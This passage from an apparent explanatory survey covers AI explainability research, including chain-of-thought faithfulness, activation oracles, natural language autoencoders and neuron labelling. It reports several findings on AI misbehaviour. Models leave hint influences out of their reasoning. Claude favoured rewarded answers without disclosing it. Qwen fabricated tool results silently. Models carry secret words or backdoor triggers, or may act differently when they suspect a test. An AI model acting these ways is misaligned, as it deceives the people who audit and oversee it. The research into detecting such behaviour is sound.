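Some of the silent cases may not be unfaithful, because models sometimes change an answer by accident when the prompt changes. The sixth hint only reordered the options so that the wrong answer came first, and it produced just 186 switches. If about 186 switches were accidental for every type of hint, they would make up more than a quarter of the 650 switches after the hint about an earlier conversation. Excluding them could raise the rate for that hint from 35.5% to about 50%.

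*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) makes a more basic objection, that a chain of thought can be faithful without mentioning the hint. Any short account leaves something out, and the professor's opinion may only have prompted the model to reconsider an option and find real arguments for it. This is a fair point about the word "unfaithful", but the model would have given a different answer without the hint, so a reader who wants to know why it gave this one needs to know about the hint.

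Planted hints are also artificial. Researchers can look for unfaithfulness without them by asking a model two opposite questions, such as whether one river is longer than another and whether it is shorter. If the model answers yes to both and gives a different argument each time, at least one argument is probably a rationalisation. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) reports that reasoning models are generally more faithful than other models, but not entirely faithful.

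Models may be especially likely to leave helpful influences out of their explanations. Young cites a study of 445 logic puzzles in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. If that holds more widely, tests with misleading hints make chains of thought look more complete than they are.

Most users learn even less, because they read only the final answer. Young searched for telltale words and found them in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. He interprets the gap as systematic suppression, but a short answer leaves out most of the reasoning anyway. In either case, an auditor who can read the chain of thought learns more than an applicant who receives only the decision letter.

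### Reasoning after the answer is settled

A chain of thought can also mislead a reader about when the model reached its conclusion. Boppana and colleagues compared three ways of predicting a model's final answer from an unfinished chain of thought. First, they trained a *probe*, a small program that predicts the answer from the model's activations. Second, they cut the reasoning short and made the model answer immediately. Third, they had another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read the text so far and report which answer, if any, the first model had settled on. If the first two methods find the answer long before the third, the model settled on it well before the text showed it.

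This happened often on a set of exam questions that mostly test recall. The probe and the forced answers were accurate almost from the start, while the reader of the text became accurate only later. On a question about the meaning of the term "New World Order", the probe was over 90% confident of DeepSeek-R1's answer before the reasoning began, yet the model wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times. In 215 of 522 responses, the probe's confidence stayed at 90% or more throughout.

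On graduate-level science questions, all three methods started with low accuracy and improved together. Boppana and colleagues compared how fast the probe's accuracy and the text reader's accuracy changed during the reasoning. For DeepSeek-R1, the difference between the two rates was 0.417 on the exam questions and 0.012 on the science questions. For GPT-OSS-120B, it was 0.435 and 0.227, so even on hard questions its text lagged behind the probe.

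"Theater" may be too harsh a word for this, since a person who checks a sum they are already sure of isn't pretending, and some checks find errors. When DeepSeek-R1 was asked what a short Python program would print, its reasoning first favored the answer for an older version of the language. The difference between versions came up late in the reasoning, and the probe's prediction changed at about the same time. But on the exam questions, the extra text contributed little on average. Stopping once the probe's confidence reached 95% kept 97% of the accuracy and used 68% fewer tokens.

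Phrases in which a model reconsiders or backtracks are some evidence of real uncertainty, because they were about twice as common per step in responses where the probe wasn't highly confident throughout. But they don't reliably show when the model changed its mind. The researchers found no consistent link between the timing of these phrases and shifts in the probe's prediction.

A straightforward loan application probably resembles the recall questions more than the science questions. If so, the chain of thought for a routine refusal may be an argument for a decision the model had already made. Developers also rely on chains of thought to spot misbehaviour. Gizmodo reported in September 2026 that, according to OpenAI's own tests, GPT-6 Astra's reasoning was substantially harder to monitor than that of earlier models.

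### States a model can put into words

Models can report some of their internal states. In July 2026, Anthropic researchers published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. For each word in a model's vocabulary, they calculated which change in the activations would, on average over 1,000 texts, make the model more likely to produce that word immediately or later. They could then use these results to identify the concepts that the model was ready to name.

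Researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. Just before the model answered "soccer", that concept was prominent in its activations. When the researchers replaced the activations for "soccer" with those for "rugby" and changed nothing else, the model reported that it had thought of rugby.

The researchers then split the model's representation of a concept into the part that matched these word directions and the rest. The first, reportable part made up only 6% to 7% of the representation's variance, but swapping it put the new concept among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped the rest. The effect of swapping the rest fell to zero when the researchers also kept it from bringing the concept back into the reportable part.

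This refutes the strict version of Sarkar's argument, because the model's report depended on an internal state that the researchers could change. The work also shows how little of the model such reports cover. According to Anthropic's summary, models don't need these representations to speak fluently, use correct grammar or recall simple facts. The representations can include the intermediate results of a calculation. When Claude worked out 3² − 2 while copying an unrelated sentence, "nine" and then "seven" appeared among the concepts it was ready to name. The routine that produces such results may well lie outside what the model can report, which would fit the addition example.

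Asking a question can also change what the model represents. The researchers gave Claude a passage in the past tense and asked it to predict the next word. It chose a suitable word, but "past" was not among the concepts it was ready to name. When the researchers instead asked for the time of the events, the concept appeared while Claude was reading the same passage. An account given afterwards may therefore name a property that the model used all along but did not hold in a form it could report. It could just as easily name one that became prominent only because somebody asked.

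### Training a model to explain itself

If models explain themselves badly because they learned to imitate human explanations, developers could train them on correct explanations of their own workings. Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, tried this with three types of question: what kind of input activates a certain pattern inside the model, how altering an activation changes the output, and how removing part of the input changes it. They obtained the correct answers with existing research methods, for instance by removing part of the input and running the model again.

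For the third type, they added hints such as "Hint: A" to multiple-choice questions and asked whether the hint would change the model's answer and, if so, to what. The table gives the percentage of completely correct predictions about Qwen3-8B, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba.

| Explainer | Effect of altering an activation | Effect of removing the hint |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, trained to explain | 64.0% | 83.4% |
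| Llama-3.1-8B, trained to explain | 54.1% | 58.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 5.0% | 8.9% |

Before training, the model predicted a change only 8.6% of the time, although the hint made a difference in about half the cases. After training, it predicted its own behaviour much better than Meta's Llama did after the same training. On the first type of question, where the target was Llama-3.1-8B, Llama also needed less data to explain itself than Qwen needed to explain Llama. With 0.8% of the training examples, Llama reached 71% of its final score for describing its own internal patterns, while Qwen reached 35% of its final score, which was lower than Llama's.

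The trained explainer is a modified copy of the target model, which stays unchanged, so this is self-explanation only in a loose sense. An explainer can also have the advantage without being the same model as the target. Two close relatives of Llama-3.1-8B described its internal patterns about as well as it did, scoring 77.0 and 77.1 out of 100 against its own 76.2. A much larger relative, whose activations were less similar, scored 74.1 at best. Li and colleagues conclude that similarity between the two models' activations predicts how good the explanations will be.

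The models best placed to explain a target model are those most like it, but they are also likely to share its blind spots. Li and colleagues insist that in high-stakes cases, people must check these explanations against tests of the target model itself. A separate model that reads activations would need such checks too.

### Which questions can a model answer about itself?

Some self-explanations are useful without any special training. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) used a test close to forward simulation. One model answers a question, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explains its answer. A second model then predicts what the first would answer about a similar patient. The explanations improved these predictions for every model in the study, and the paper concludes that they contain information an outside observer lacks. But a model made the predictions, and people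 may be more easily persuaded by a plausible but wrong explanation.

A model's account of its own decision is most useful when its truth doesn't depend on what happened inside the model. Sarkar gives the example of an AI system that writes spreadsheet formulas. The user needs to know what a formula does, and can check an explanation of that without knowing how the system produced the formula. An applicant can likewise check whether the bank's rules allow a refusal for missed payments, even if the model refused for another reason. Sarkar also suggests that when a model is asked to explain itself, its reply should begin with a disclaimer that it can't, and then give arguments for and against its answer. The disclaimer now seems too strong as a statement of principle, but it is a sensible default.

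The steps in a chain of thought deserve more trust when the problem is hard enough that the model needs them to reach the answer, though something else may still have influenced the result. If the model mentions the branch manager's note as a reason, an auditor has a good lead to investigate. The auditor learns much less if the model doesn't mention it. If the note changed the outcome of 100 decisions and the model disclosed this as often as Young's models disclosed the professor's opinion, about 46 of those decisions would appear unaffected by it.

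A model's account of its own decisions is least reliable about how it carried out a computation, how early it reached its answer, and which factors did not influence that answer. A regulator asking whether place of birth affected a decision therefore still needs independent evidence.

People can often find out what would change a decision by changing the input and running the model again, without relying on the model's own account. Li and colleagues' trained model was wrong about the effect of a hint in roughly one case in six, whereas running the target model without the hint shows the effect directly. The account can still help people decide what to test. If, according to the model's account, another year in the job would be enough for an applicant, the bank can add the year to the application and run it again.

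## Can a second model explain what happens inside the first?

Rerunning an application with details changed shows what would change the decision, but not what else the model inferred about the applicant, such as their birthplace, based on their name. Such an inference would be somewhere in the activations, which in a large model are thousands of numbers per token in every layer. Researchers have trained other language models to describe these numbers in words, so readers don't have to rely on the first model's account of itself.

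### Labelling one neuron at a time

In 2023, Steven Bills, Nick Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI had GPT-4 label the neurons of GPT-2 XL, a model from 2019. GPT-4 first saw short texts with numbers showing how strongly a neuron had responded to each token, and wrote a label such as "words to do with cooking". GPT-4 then took the reader's role in forward simulation, using the label to predict the neuron's response to each token in a text without the numbers. Each label's score was the correlation between the predicted and real responses, so a perfect label would score 1 and a useless one about 0.

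Most labels scored poorly. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that the project interpreted only 1.7% of the model's 307,200 neurons. Those were the neurons whose labels scored above 0.7. The score is a correlation, and its square is the share of the variation in a neuron's activity that the label's predictions account for, so even a label that scores 0.7 leaves about half of that variation unexplained. Labels written by people also scored poorly.

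Both models are long out of date, so these scores are mainly of historical interest. A low score also doesn't prove that a neuron was unreadable, since it can come from a bad label, a bad prediction based on a good label, or a neuron that no short label fits. The procedure remains more useful than the scores because it tests whether a label predicts the neuron's activity.

### Asking questions about activations

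A label describes what a neuron does across many texts, but a reader often wants to know what the model was doing in a particular case. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained models to answer questions about another model's activations.

An activation oracle starts as a copy of the target model, so the two represent information in much the same way. Suppose the target model has read a film review. The researchers copy its activations at some of the words and write a prompt for the oracle with one placeholder for each, followed by a question such as "Is this a positive sentiment?" After the oracle's second layer, they add each copied activation **v** to the oracle's own activation **h** at the placeholder:

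**h**′ = **h** + |**h**| × **v** / |**v**|.

The bars stand for the length of a vector, so the formula scales **v** to the length of **h** before adding it. The oracle then generates a text answer without receiving the review's text.

The oracles learned from about a million examples of three tasks:

- answering questions about an assistant's instructions, for instance what tone it used after a developer had told it to talk like a pirate;
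- answering yes/no questions about a text, such as whether a statement in it was true;
- predicting up to 20 tokens that came just before or after the ones the activations belonged to.

Examples for the prediction task are plentiful because any text can supply them. Training an oracle for Qwen3-8B took only ten hours on a single processor.

Karvonen and colleagues then tested the oracles on four kinds of model that concealed information. In the Taboo test, each of 20 models gave hints about a secret word without saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that examines a model's internals. Another model secretly followed coded instructions, and the oracle was only slightly ahead on that test, at 59% to 52%. The oracle also beat the earlier methods on models that had learned the user's gender but denied having that information.

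The fourth test used models trained partly on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous ideas for extreme sports. An AI auditor received either the oracle's answers or the output of a more specialised method, and scored about two out of five with each. A score of two meant the auditor had identified the subject of the bad advice. To score higher, it had to notice that something was wrong with the model. Most of these models behaved well on other subjects, so there may have been little to notice.

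On one of the three secret-keeping tests, the oracle did worse than writing "The secret is" and letting the model finish the sentence, which doesn't require the activations. On Taboo, the oracle was right only 21% of the time. It wasn't trained to express uncertainty, so it often answers when it is only guessing.

If a model will answer questions, asking it directly can work much better than asking an oracle. The researchers trained three models on biographies of 100 fictional people, then gave oracles the activations from a sentence that contained only a person's name. The oracles correctly answered about 14% of questions such as what the person's favourite food was, up from 5% without oracle training. The models got more than 80% right when the researchers asked them directly.

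Oracles are also sensitive to how a question is worded, which makes them awkward to use on safety questions. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained oracles for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The oracles' scores rose or fell by up to ten points when the researchers reworded a question, for instance by changing "Why did the assistant answer with this?" to a question that mentioned ethical concern. When asked about a reply on getting past electronic locks, one oracle produced an irrelevant, made-up story about memorable brand names.

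These oracles had only basic training on a single set of questions, so better ones may give more consistent answers. But an oracle can always use the question itself to produce a plausible answer. An auditor who asks whether the bank's model guessed the applicant's place of birth may get a yes simply because the question suggested it.

### Turning activations into text and back

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore propose the *natural language autoencoder* (NLA), which doesn't involve asking a question. An NLA consists of two more copies of the target model, which the researchers train together.

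They take an activation **h** from one token, usually in a layer about two-thirds of the way through the target model. The first copy, the *verbaliser*, receives **h** in place of a word in a fixed prompt and writes a description of up to about 500 tokens. The second copy, the *reconstructor*, sees only this description and has to produce a list of numbers **ĥ** as close to **h** as possible. The squared error is

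|**h** − **ĥ**|²,

the sum of the squared differences between the two lists. The reconstructor learns by adjusting its weights to reduce this error. The verbaliser writes several descriptions of the same activation, and training makes those that led to smaller errors more likely in future.

The researchers measure progress by comparing the NLA's average error with the error from always guessing the mean activation. If guessing the mean gives an error of 0.4 and the NLA's error is 0.1, the NLA explains 1 − 0.1/0.4 = 0.75 of the variance. The finished NLAs explained 0.6 to 0.8 of the variance.

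This error doesn't measure whether a person can read the description, and in some early runs the text turned to gibberish while the reconstructions got better. The researchers therefore began by training both copies on readable text. They had Claude Opus 4.5 read passages and list what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of each one. The verbaliser learned to write these lists from the activations, and the reconstructor learned to recover the activations from the lists. After this step alone, the reconstructions explained 0.3 to 0.4 of the variance. In the main phase of training, the researchers also penalised the verbaliser for drifting too far from the style of the lists.

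The descriptions are readable because the verbaliser first learned to imitate another model's guesses about what activations contain. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that this training introduces unknown biases, which they did not study closely.

### What does an accurate reconstruction prove?

We can't look up what an activation means, so Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* counts a description as good if it leads to an accurate reconstruction of the activation. An accurate reconstruction shows that the text contains information about the activation that the reconstructor can use, but a person reading the same text might learn something else, or nothing.

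The two copies could, for example, develop a private code in which the order of the bullet points carries the message. To check, the researchers shuffled the points, paraphrased the text and translated it into French. Each change made the reconstructions only slightly worse, and the effect didn't grow during training. Most of the information therefore seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

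But a statement can be informative and false. In one example, the target model had read a text about Korean historical records. The NLA described the text as referring to the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, a chronicle the text didn't mention. A reconstructor can still use this description to identify the correct subject, Korean history, but a person reading it would be misled about what the text contained.

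The researchers tested this by deleting single claims from the descriptions. On average, deleting a true claim increased the error more than deleting a false one, but deleting a false claim related to the text increased it more than deleting an unrelated one. Related false claims therefore help with reconstruction. The results for individual texts were too noisy to tell which claims to believe. If a description of the bank's model included "applicant born abroad", the phrase might reduce the error only because the model had detected an unusual surname.

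An editing experiment gives better evidence that the descriptions capture something the model uses. Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a rhyme whose first line ended in "grab it", and the NLA's description at the end of that line mentioned a rabbit. The researchers edited the description to be about a mouse, used the reconstructor to turn both versions into activations, and added the difference to Claude's own activation. About half the time, Claude then wrote a line ending in "mouse" or "house", though some of these lines were odd.

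In another experiment, a user asked Claude for an odd number, but the developer's instructions included a formula that rewarded even ones. Claude almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description and altered the activation to match, Claude gave odd numbers much more often. The edit didn't mention odd numbers, so it seems to have changed how Claude understood the situation. But the behaviour was fragile, and the researchers couldn't reproduce it with the public version of the model.

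### Claims that nobody can look up

NLAs make false claims about the text at a substantial rate, which stayed roughly flat throughout training. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about the general theme were true more often than names and supposed quotations, and that claims repeated at several neighbouring tokens were more reliable than those that appeared once. They advise reading the descriptions for themes.

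People can check an NLA's claims about a text by reading the text, but they have no such check for its claims about what the model was thinking, which are the kind they need an NLA for. The researchers therefore changed what the model should have been thinking and tested whether the NLA's descriptions changed too.

They used this method to look for the suspicion that a conversation is only a test. This matters because a model might behave better when it thinks someone is testing it. They read the activations at 50 random tokens in each conversation and counted the model as suspicious if any of the 50 descriptions mentioned this suspicion. The method flagged two ordinary programming sessions (4%), both of which were about designing tests. It flagged more than 5% of conversations in 10 of 16 evaluations, including seven in which the model never voiced suspicion. Making the prompts more realistic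 lowered the rate or left it unchanged.

The rates don't measure how often the model was suspicious. In one evaluation, which tests whether a model will resort to blackmail, suspicion showed up less often in the descriptions than in the model's own words, because the 50 random tokens mostly fell outside the short passages where the model wrote about it.

### Reading the activations or guessing from the text?

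An explainer that receives a target model's activations may still reveal nothing about that model, because it could reconstruct the text from the activations and then answer using what it learned in its own training. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) tests this with Patchscopes, an older method that needs no training, and LIT, an early relative of activation oracles. The questions, taken from earlier studies, concerned simple facts such as the currency of a country mentioned in the text. For comparison, the researchers gave the text and the question to the same language model without any activations.

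| Correct answers, average of six kinds of question | Llama | Ministral |
|---|---|---|
| LIT, from activations | 64% | 61% |
| Patchscopes, from activations | 38% | 27% |
| The model alone, from the text | 64% | 68% |

The activations brought no benefit. The researchers also trained a model to recover the text from the activations, then gave the recovered text to an ordinary language model. This method did about as well as LIT on most kinds of question. On questions about currencies, it was right 82% of the time, compared with 79% for LIT.

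These results show that the questions were a poor test, since a method could pass by reading only the text. Li and colleagues then designed a stricter test, in which the explainer and the target model had learned different things. The explainer's answers often reflected what the explainer itself had learned. An explainer for the bank could make the same mistake. It has probably learned that banks refuse people who miss payments, so it might give this as the reason whenever an application mentions a missed payment, regardless of how the bank's model used that information.

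The Taboo test is harder to pass from the text alone because the secret word isn't in it, and scores are correspondingly low. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the quantitative tests they ran during training don't settle the question for NLAs, because a language model with the full text would probably have done well on all of them.

### Testing NLAs on auditors' questions

*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, November 2026) describes tests that more closely resemble an auditor's work, with Qwen3-8B as the target model.

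One test covered information that Qwen registers but can't report. Qwen read blog posts, old books and English essays, and had to say how old the blogger was, when the book was written or what the essayist's first language was. For each of 32 wordings of the question, it answered once from the text and once from NLA descriptions of its own activations. It was more accurate with the descriptions for almost every wording, so the NLA did reveal something that Qwen couldn't get by answering questions about the text. But Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger model, did far better from the text alone than Qwen did with either source. For questions like these, an auditor might learn more by giving the text to a stronger model than by looking inside a weaker one.

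In another test, an AI judge had to decide from the NLA's description alone whether a misleading hint had caused Qwen's wrong answer. The researchers gave Qwen 30 questions in which a black square marked the right option, then one in which it marked a wrong option. To check whether the hint had caused the error, they removed it and looked at whether Qwen's answer changed.

In the third test, Qwen had to look something up with a broken tool, and the researchers kept the cases in which it made up a result without saying so. They searched the descriptions for signs that Qwen represented the result as false, such as the phrase "mock license records". This check wrongly flagged only about 1% of honest conversations.

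Bazzani and Mossing also tried four changes to the method. They gave the verbaliser activations from 28 layers instead of one, added a summary of the activations at earlier tokens, trained a version that could read the average of up to 256 neighbouring activations, and rewarded accurate claims. An NLA with all of these changes except the averaging did better than the original on most tests, and more of its claims about the text were true.

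The reward for accuracy has two drawbacks. When the researchers applied it throughout training, the descriptions became vague. For example, one text announced an event of Cornell's Korean language programme. The original NLA wrongly placed it at Berkeley and at Loyola in Chicago, while the NLA trained for accuracy called it an academic event to do with Korean language or culture, "likely university setting". Limiting the reward to a short final phase largely avoided this. The second drawback is harder to fix, because the AI judge could only compare claims with the text and its likely continuations, so it neither rewarded nor penalised claims about the model's inner state.

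The tests also confirmed that a better reconstruction is not always a better explanation. All the scores rose steeply during the first 100 of 500 rounds of training. After that, the reconstructions kept improving, but the descriptions became less likely to reveal how Qwen had solved a maths problem or when a book was written. The researchers suspect that the verbaliser dropped details that mattered to an auditor in favour of others that helped more with the reconstruction. A verbaliser could take this to an extreme by copying out the text. One experimental version, which received the activations of 12 consecutive tokens, quoted 11 tokens in a row on average, compared with about three for the original.

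Results on the hint test didn't improve with any of the changes, or with training beyond the first 100 rounds. Bazzani and Mossing cite another 2026 study, by Adam Karvonen and colleagues, in which several methods that read activations, including NLAs, were no better than reading the conversation at predicting whether changing the prompt would change the model's behaviour. The activations may contain little information about what the model would have done in other circumstances. If so, running the model again is a better way to answer such questions.

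### Why Claude answered in Russian

The best-documented success of NLAs comes from Anthropic's audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. Early versions of the model sometimes replied in Russian, Arabic or another language to people who had written only in English. The auditors had no precise question to ask, so they read the NLA's descriptions of one such conversation. The descriptions repeatedly suggested that the user's first language was really Russian, long before the model wrote any Russian.

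The descriptions referred to Russian before the user mentioned vodka, which might have explained the switch. When the auditors replaced "vodka" with "champagne", Claude still answered in Russian. They found the same pattern in four more conversations, each with a different language, and the descriptions almost never referred to a language other than the one Claude would use.

This suggested that somebody might have translated training prompts into English but forgotten to translate the answers, which would have taught the model to look for hints of the user's "real" language. The auditors searched the training data and found examples of this kind.

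The auditors used the NLA for ideas about where to look. The evidence is the faulty training data, which a person can read without trusting the NLA and which the developer can correct. The circularity argument doesn't account for this kind of checking. It also helped that the auditors worked at Anthropic. An outside auditor could have read NLA descriptions of an open model but might not have had access to its training data.

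Auditors outside the developer can also use published NLAs to find out what further training changed in a model. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) subtracts the original model's activation from the retrained model's and has the NLA describe the difference. This revealed the secret word for most of the Taboo models. The method was worse than the best existing methods at detecting models that had learned from harmful advice, but better than a method without access to the internals.

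Descriptions also take much longer to read than the conversation they explain. A conversation of 10,000 tokens, or about 7,500 words, has 10,000 activations in each layer. At 500 tokens each, the descriptions for one layer would total around 3.75 million words, which would take a person about 260 hours to read. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical even to generate the descriptions for conversations longer than this, so an auditor has to choose which tokens to examine.

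The choice affects what the auditor finds. When Bazzani and Mossing averaged neighbouring activations to save time, wider averages made invented facts easier to detect, up to a point, because activations throughout the passage encoded that the facts were invented. The same averaging hid Taboo's secret words, which appeared mainly at the start of the model's reply.

### Examples that anyone can rerun

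In *Towards Interpreting Any Residual Stream Direction by Scaling Activation Inversion*, De Schamphelaere, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) try to avoid claims that nobody can check. Their explainer writes a new text that should produce a similar activation in the target model, rather than describing the original activation. Anyone with access to the target model can run the text and compare the two activations.

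A similarity of 1 means that two activations point in the same direction, and 0 means that they are unrelated. A single generated text scored 0.80 on average, and the best of 64 scored 0.87. The closest match in 10 million tokens of ordinary text scored 0.60.

In another test, an AI judge had to identify a concept from eight of these texts, choosing from ten options. It was right 96% of the time, compared with 93% when it read NLA descriptions. This difference may be due to chance.

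The check shows that a text has the intended effect on the target model, but the reader still has to work out what the texts have in common, which can be difficult. When another model summarised what certain components of the activations respond to, it did worse with the generated texts than with passages from real documents. The explainer can also miss what triggers a behaviour. The researchers trained small additions to a model that made it behave differently after a secret trigger. When the trigger was a word such as "Norway", up to 69% of the texts named it, but none did when it was a three-digit code.

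### Are most neurons readable after all?

Oracles and NLAs became popular partly because single neurons seemed hard to interpret, since many respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation, called *superposition*, is that there are far more concepts than neurons, so a network has to pack several concepts into each neuron. On 15 October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the company Goodfire, who had worked on the GPT-2 experiment, argued in the essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers had misread the evidence.

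His main example is a neuron in an early image-recognition model that responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers long cited it as proof that networks mix concepts arbitrarily. Cammarata thinks the neuron detects V-shaped outlines, which would explain why it also responds to foxes' faces and pointed flames, but not to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell.

He thinks a neuron first learns one pattern, then adds related ones as training goes on. Hyperdimensional gives his example of a neuron in a language model that responds to the letters "iy", then to "diy", and finally to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain the sequence "iy".

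IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* gives the researcher's estimates for Qwen3-32B, a larger relative of Qwen3-8B. About 90% of its "neuron poles" have one main function, roughly 7% have two related ones, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. A pole is apparently one of the two directions, positive or negative, in which a neuron can respond. After re-examining a random sample of 500 neurons from GPT-2 XL, he now thinks about 70% have one main meaning.

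These figures don't show that the readable share has risen from 1.7% to 70% or 90%, because the old figure counted labels that passed a numerical test of prediction, while the new ones count neurons that seem to have a main job. thezvi makes the same point in *I Can See Everything*, while calling the work a solid contribution. The 70% figure depends more on how generously one defines a "main job" than on the sample size, since with 500 neurons it is unlikely to be off by more than about four points.

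Cammarata worked with modern AI tools, and he expects AI agents to do much of this analysis in future. Agents make it feasible to study millions of neurons, but they are also good at finding a common thread in any list of examples. Hyperdimensional describes a hypothetical neuron that responds to sports cars, shotguns, kiwifruit, ceramic tiles and insulin, with the proposed label "products of Italy". If the label is right, the neuron should also respond to Italian products that weren't on the list. The V-shape label does well on this kind of test, but we would need to know how many of the other labels do to judge the 90% figure. Cammarata calls the audit preliminary and his essay a working hypothesis, and a technical paper is still to come.

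Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". According to IBTimes UK, he thinks the essay defines a single meaning too loosely and several of its examples still look like mixtures. The strings "iy" and "do it yourself" may well share a history in the network, but someone told that the neuron detects "iy" won't expect it to respond to the full phrase.

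Nanda also doubts that labels can ever give a complete picture. In his example, reported by Hindustan Times, a neuron for pointed objects forms part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with a neuron for socks. Both labels would be correct, but they wouldn't reveal the plan.

### One line per neuron

Suppose Cammarata is right and every neuron in Qwen3-32B gets an accurate label. The model's published configuration lists 64 layers with 25,600 neurons each, or 1,638,400 in total. At ten words per label, the list would have about 16.4 million words. A person reading 238 words per minute would need about 1,150 hours to finish it, or nearly seven months of full-time work. If each neuron needs a label for both poles, reading the list would take more than a year. To look for combinations like the one in Nanda's example, the reader would have to consider over 1.3 trillion pairs.

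Reading the whole list still wouldn't tell someone why the model refused a particular loan, because the list doesn't show which neurons caused the refusal. A filter has to pick those out, and it can pick the wrong ones if it chooses the neurons with the clearest labels. Munigety (2026), in *From Correlation to Cause*, studied how a small version of GPT-2 completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". He found components of the activations that responded strongly to one name, but when he removed 15 of them at once, the model still chose the right name 98% of the time. The components that responded most exclusively to one name tended to affect the answer less than the others did. This was one small model doing one simple task, but it shows that a component that is easy to interpret may contribute little to the model's answer.

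A better filter would select neurons by their effect on the score. The bank could switch off each neuron in turn, run the application again and list those whose removal changes the score by more than a set amount. This doesn't require another language model, and a person can understand the rule. It would still miss any two neurons that do the same job, because when one is switched off, the other still does it.

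## Do explanations help people catch an AI's mistakes?

A bank employee can't tell whether a refusal was a mistake from a list of the neurons or features behind it, even if the list is correct. Many developers add explanations hoping that a bad decision will come with a visibly bad reason. But if the reason looks fine, the employee may accept the bad decision. Researchers use the term *over-reliance* for accepting an AI's output when it is wrong. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) describe it as the most frequent error in experiments on people who make decisions with an AI's help, in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*.

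### Four outcomes that are easy to confuse

Experiments on explanations measure at least four outcomes: trust (how reliable people think the AI is), felt understanding (how well they think they understand it), agreement (how often they accept its answers), and accuracy (how many of their final decisions are correct). In *Effects of Explanations in Human-AI Interaction*, Reinhard, Li and colleagues (2026) reviewed 107 papers with such experiments. Trust was among the outcomes these papers reported most often, while only a small portion measured how well people did at the task.

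Suppose an AI answers 100 yes/no questions and gets 80 right. A reader sees each answer with an explanation and either accepts the answer or chooses the opposite.

| What the reader accepts | Right answers accepted, out of 80 | Wrong answers accepted, out of 20 | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 80 | 20 | 80 |
| 95% of all answers, right or wrong | 76 | 19 | 77 |
| 90% of the right and 40% of the wrong answers | 72 | 8 | 84 |
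| Half of all answers, right or wrong | 40 | 10 | 50 |

The reader who accepts 72 right answers and 8 wrong ones rejects the other 12 wrong ones, which makes 72 + 12 = 84 correct decisions. That is more than the AI's 80, even though the reader rejects eight right answers. Because the AI gives four right answers for every wrong one, a reader has to reject wrong answers at more than four times the rate of right ones to beat it. Someone who rejects 10% of the right answers and 30% of the wrong ones makes only 72 + 6 = 78 correct decisions.

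The last row shows how researchers can mistake persuasion for understanding. If an explanation convinces the reader who accepts half the answers to accept them all, that reader's score rises from 50 to 80, even though they don't recognise a single mistake. To help people catch mistakes, an explanation has to make them better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

### When people and the AI are equally good

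Early experiments often reported that explanations improved decisions, but Bansal, Wu and colleagues noticed that the AI in these experiments was usually far better at the task than the people (*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, 2020). In one experiment, people recognised fake hotel reviews 51% of the time alone and 75% of the time with the AI's help. The AI alone scored 87%, so people would have done better by accepting all its answers.

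Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally accurate. They recruited 1,626 people online to judge whether 50 beer reviews or 50 book reviews were positive, or to answer 20 questions from the US law school admission test. Some worked alone. Others saw the AI's answer and its confidence, an estimate of the probability that it was right. The rest also saw an explanation, either highlighted words in the reviews or a short written argument for the test questions. Participants earned a bonus for each correct answer, and those judging reviews could earn a larger one for doing better than the AI.

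On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. People who saw the AI's answer and confidence were right 89% of the time, so they did catch some of its mistakes. Those who also saw an explanation were right 88% of the time, which was not a statistically significant difference. On the other two tasks, adding explanations didn't significantly improve accuracy either.

The average combines two opposite effects. On the beer reviews and the test questions, explaining the AI's answer made people more likely to agree with it, whether it was right or wrong. This made them more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong.

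On the book reviews, however, people who saw an explanation did about 5% better when the AI was wrong than people who saw only its confidence. Most people could judge the reviews the AI got wrong correctly without help, and Bansal and colleagues suspect that participants saw the AI make obvious mistakes and learned to rely on it less. Participants found out after every review whether they had been right. A bank employee who refuses a loan doesn't get this kind of feedback, because the bank never learns whether the applicant would have repaid it.

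The explanations improved people's opinions of the system much more than their decisions. A researcher chose one set of explanations by hand, and these argued for both answers when the AI was unsure. On the beer reviews, 70% of participants who saw them found the AI useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only its confidence. On the test questions, the figures were 63% and 45%. A company that relied on its staff's opinions would probably keep the explanations, even if they did little to improve decisions.

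### When checking is cheaper than doing the task

Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that such results occur because checking an answer takes effort, which people make when it seems worthwhile. Checking an argument about a test question requires reading and understanding the question, which is most of the work of answering it. An explanation should help more when the task is hard and the explanation is quick to check.

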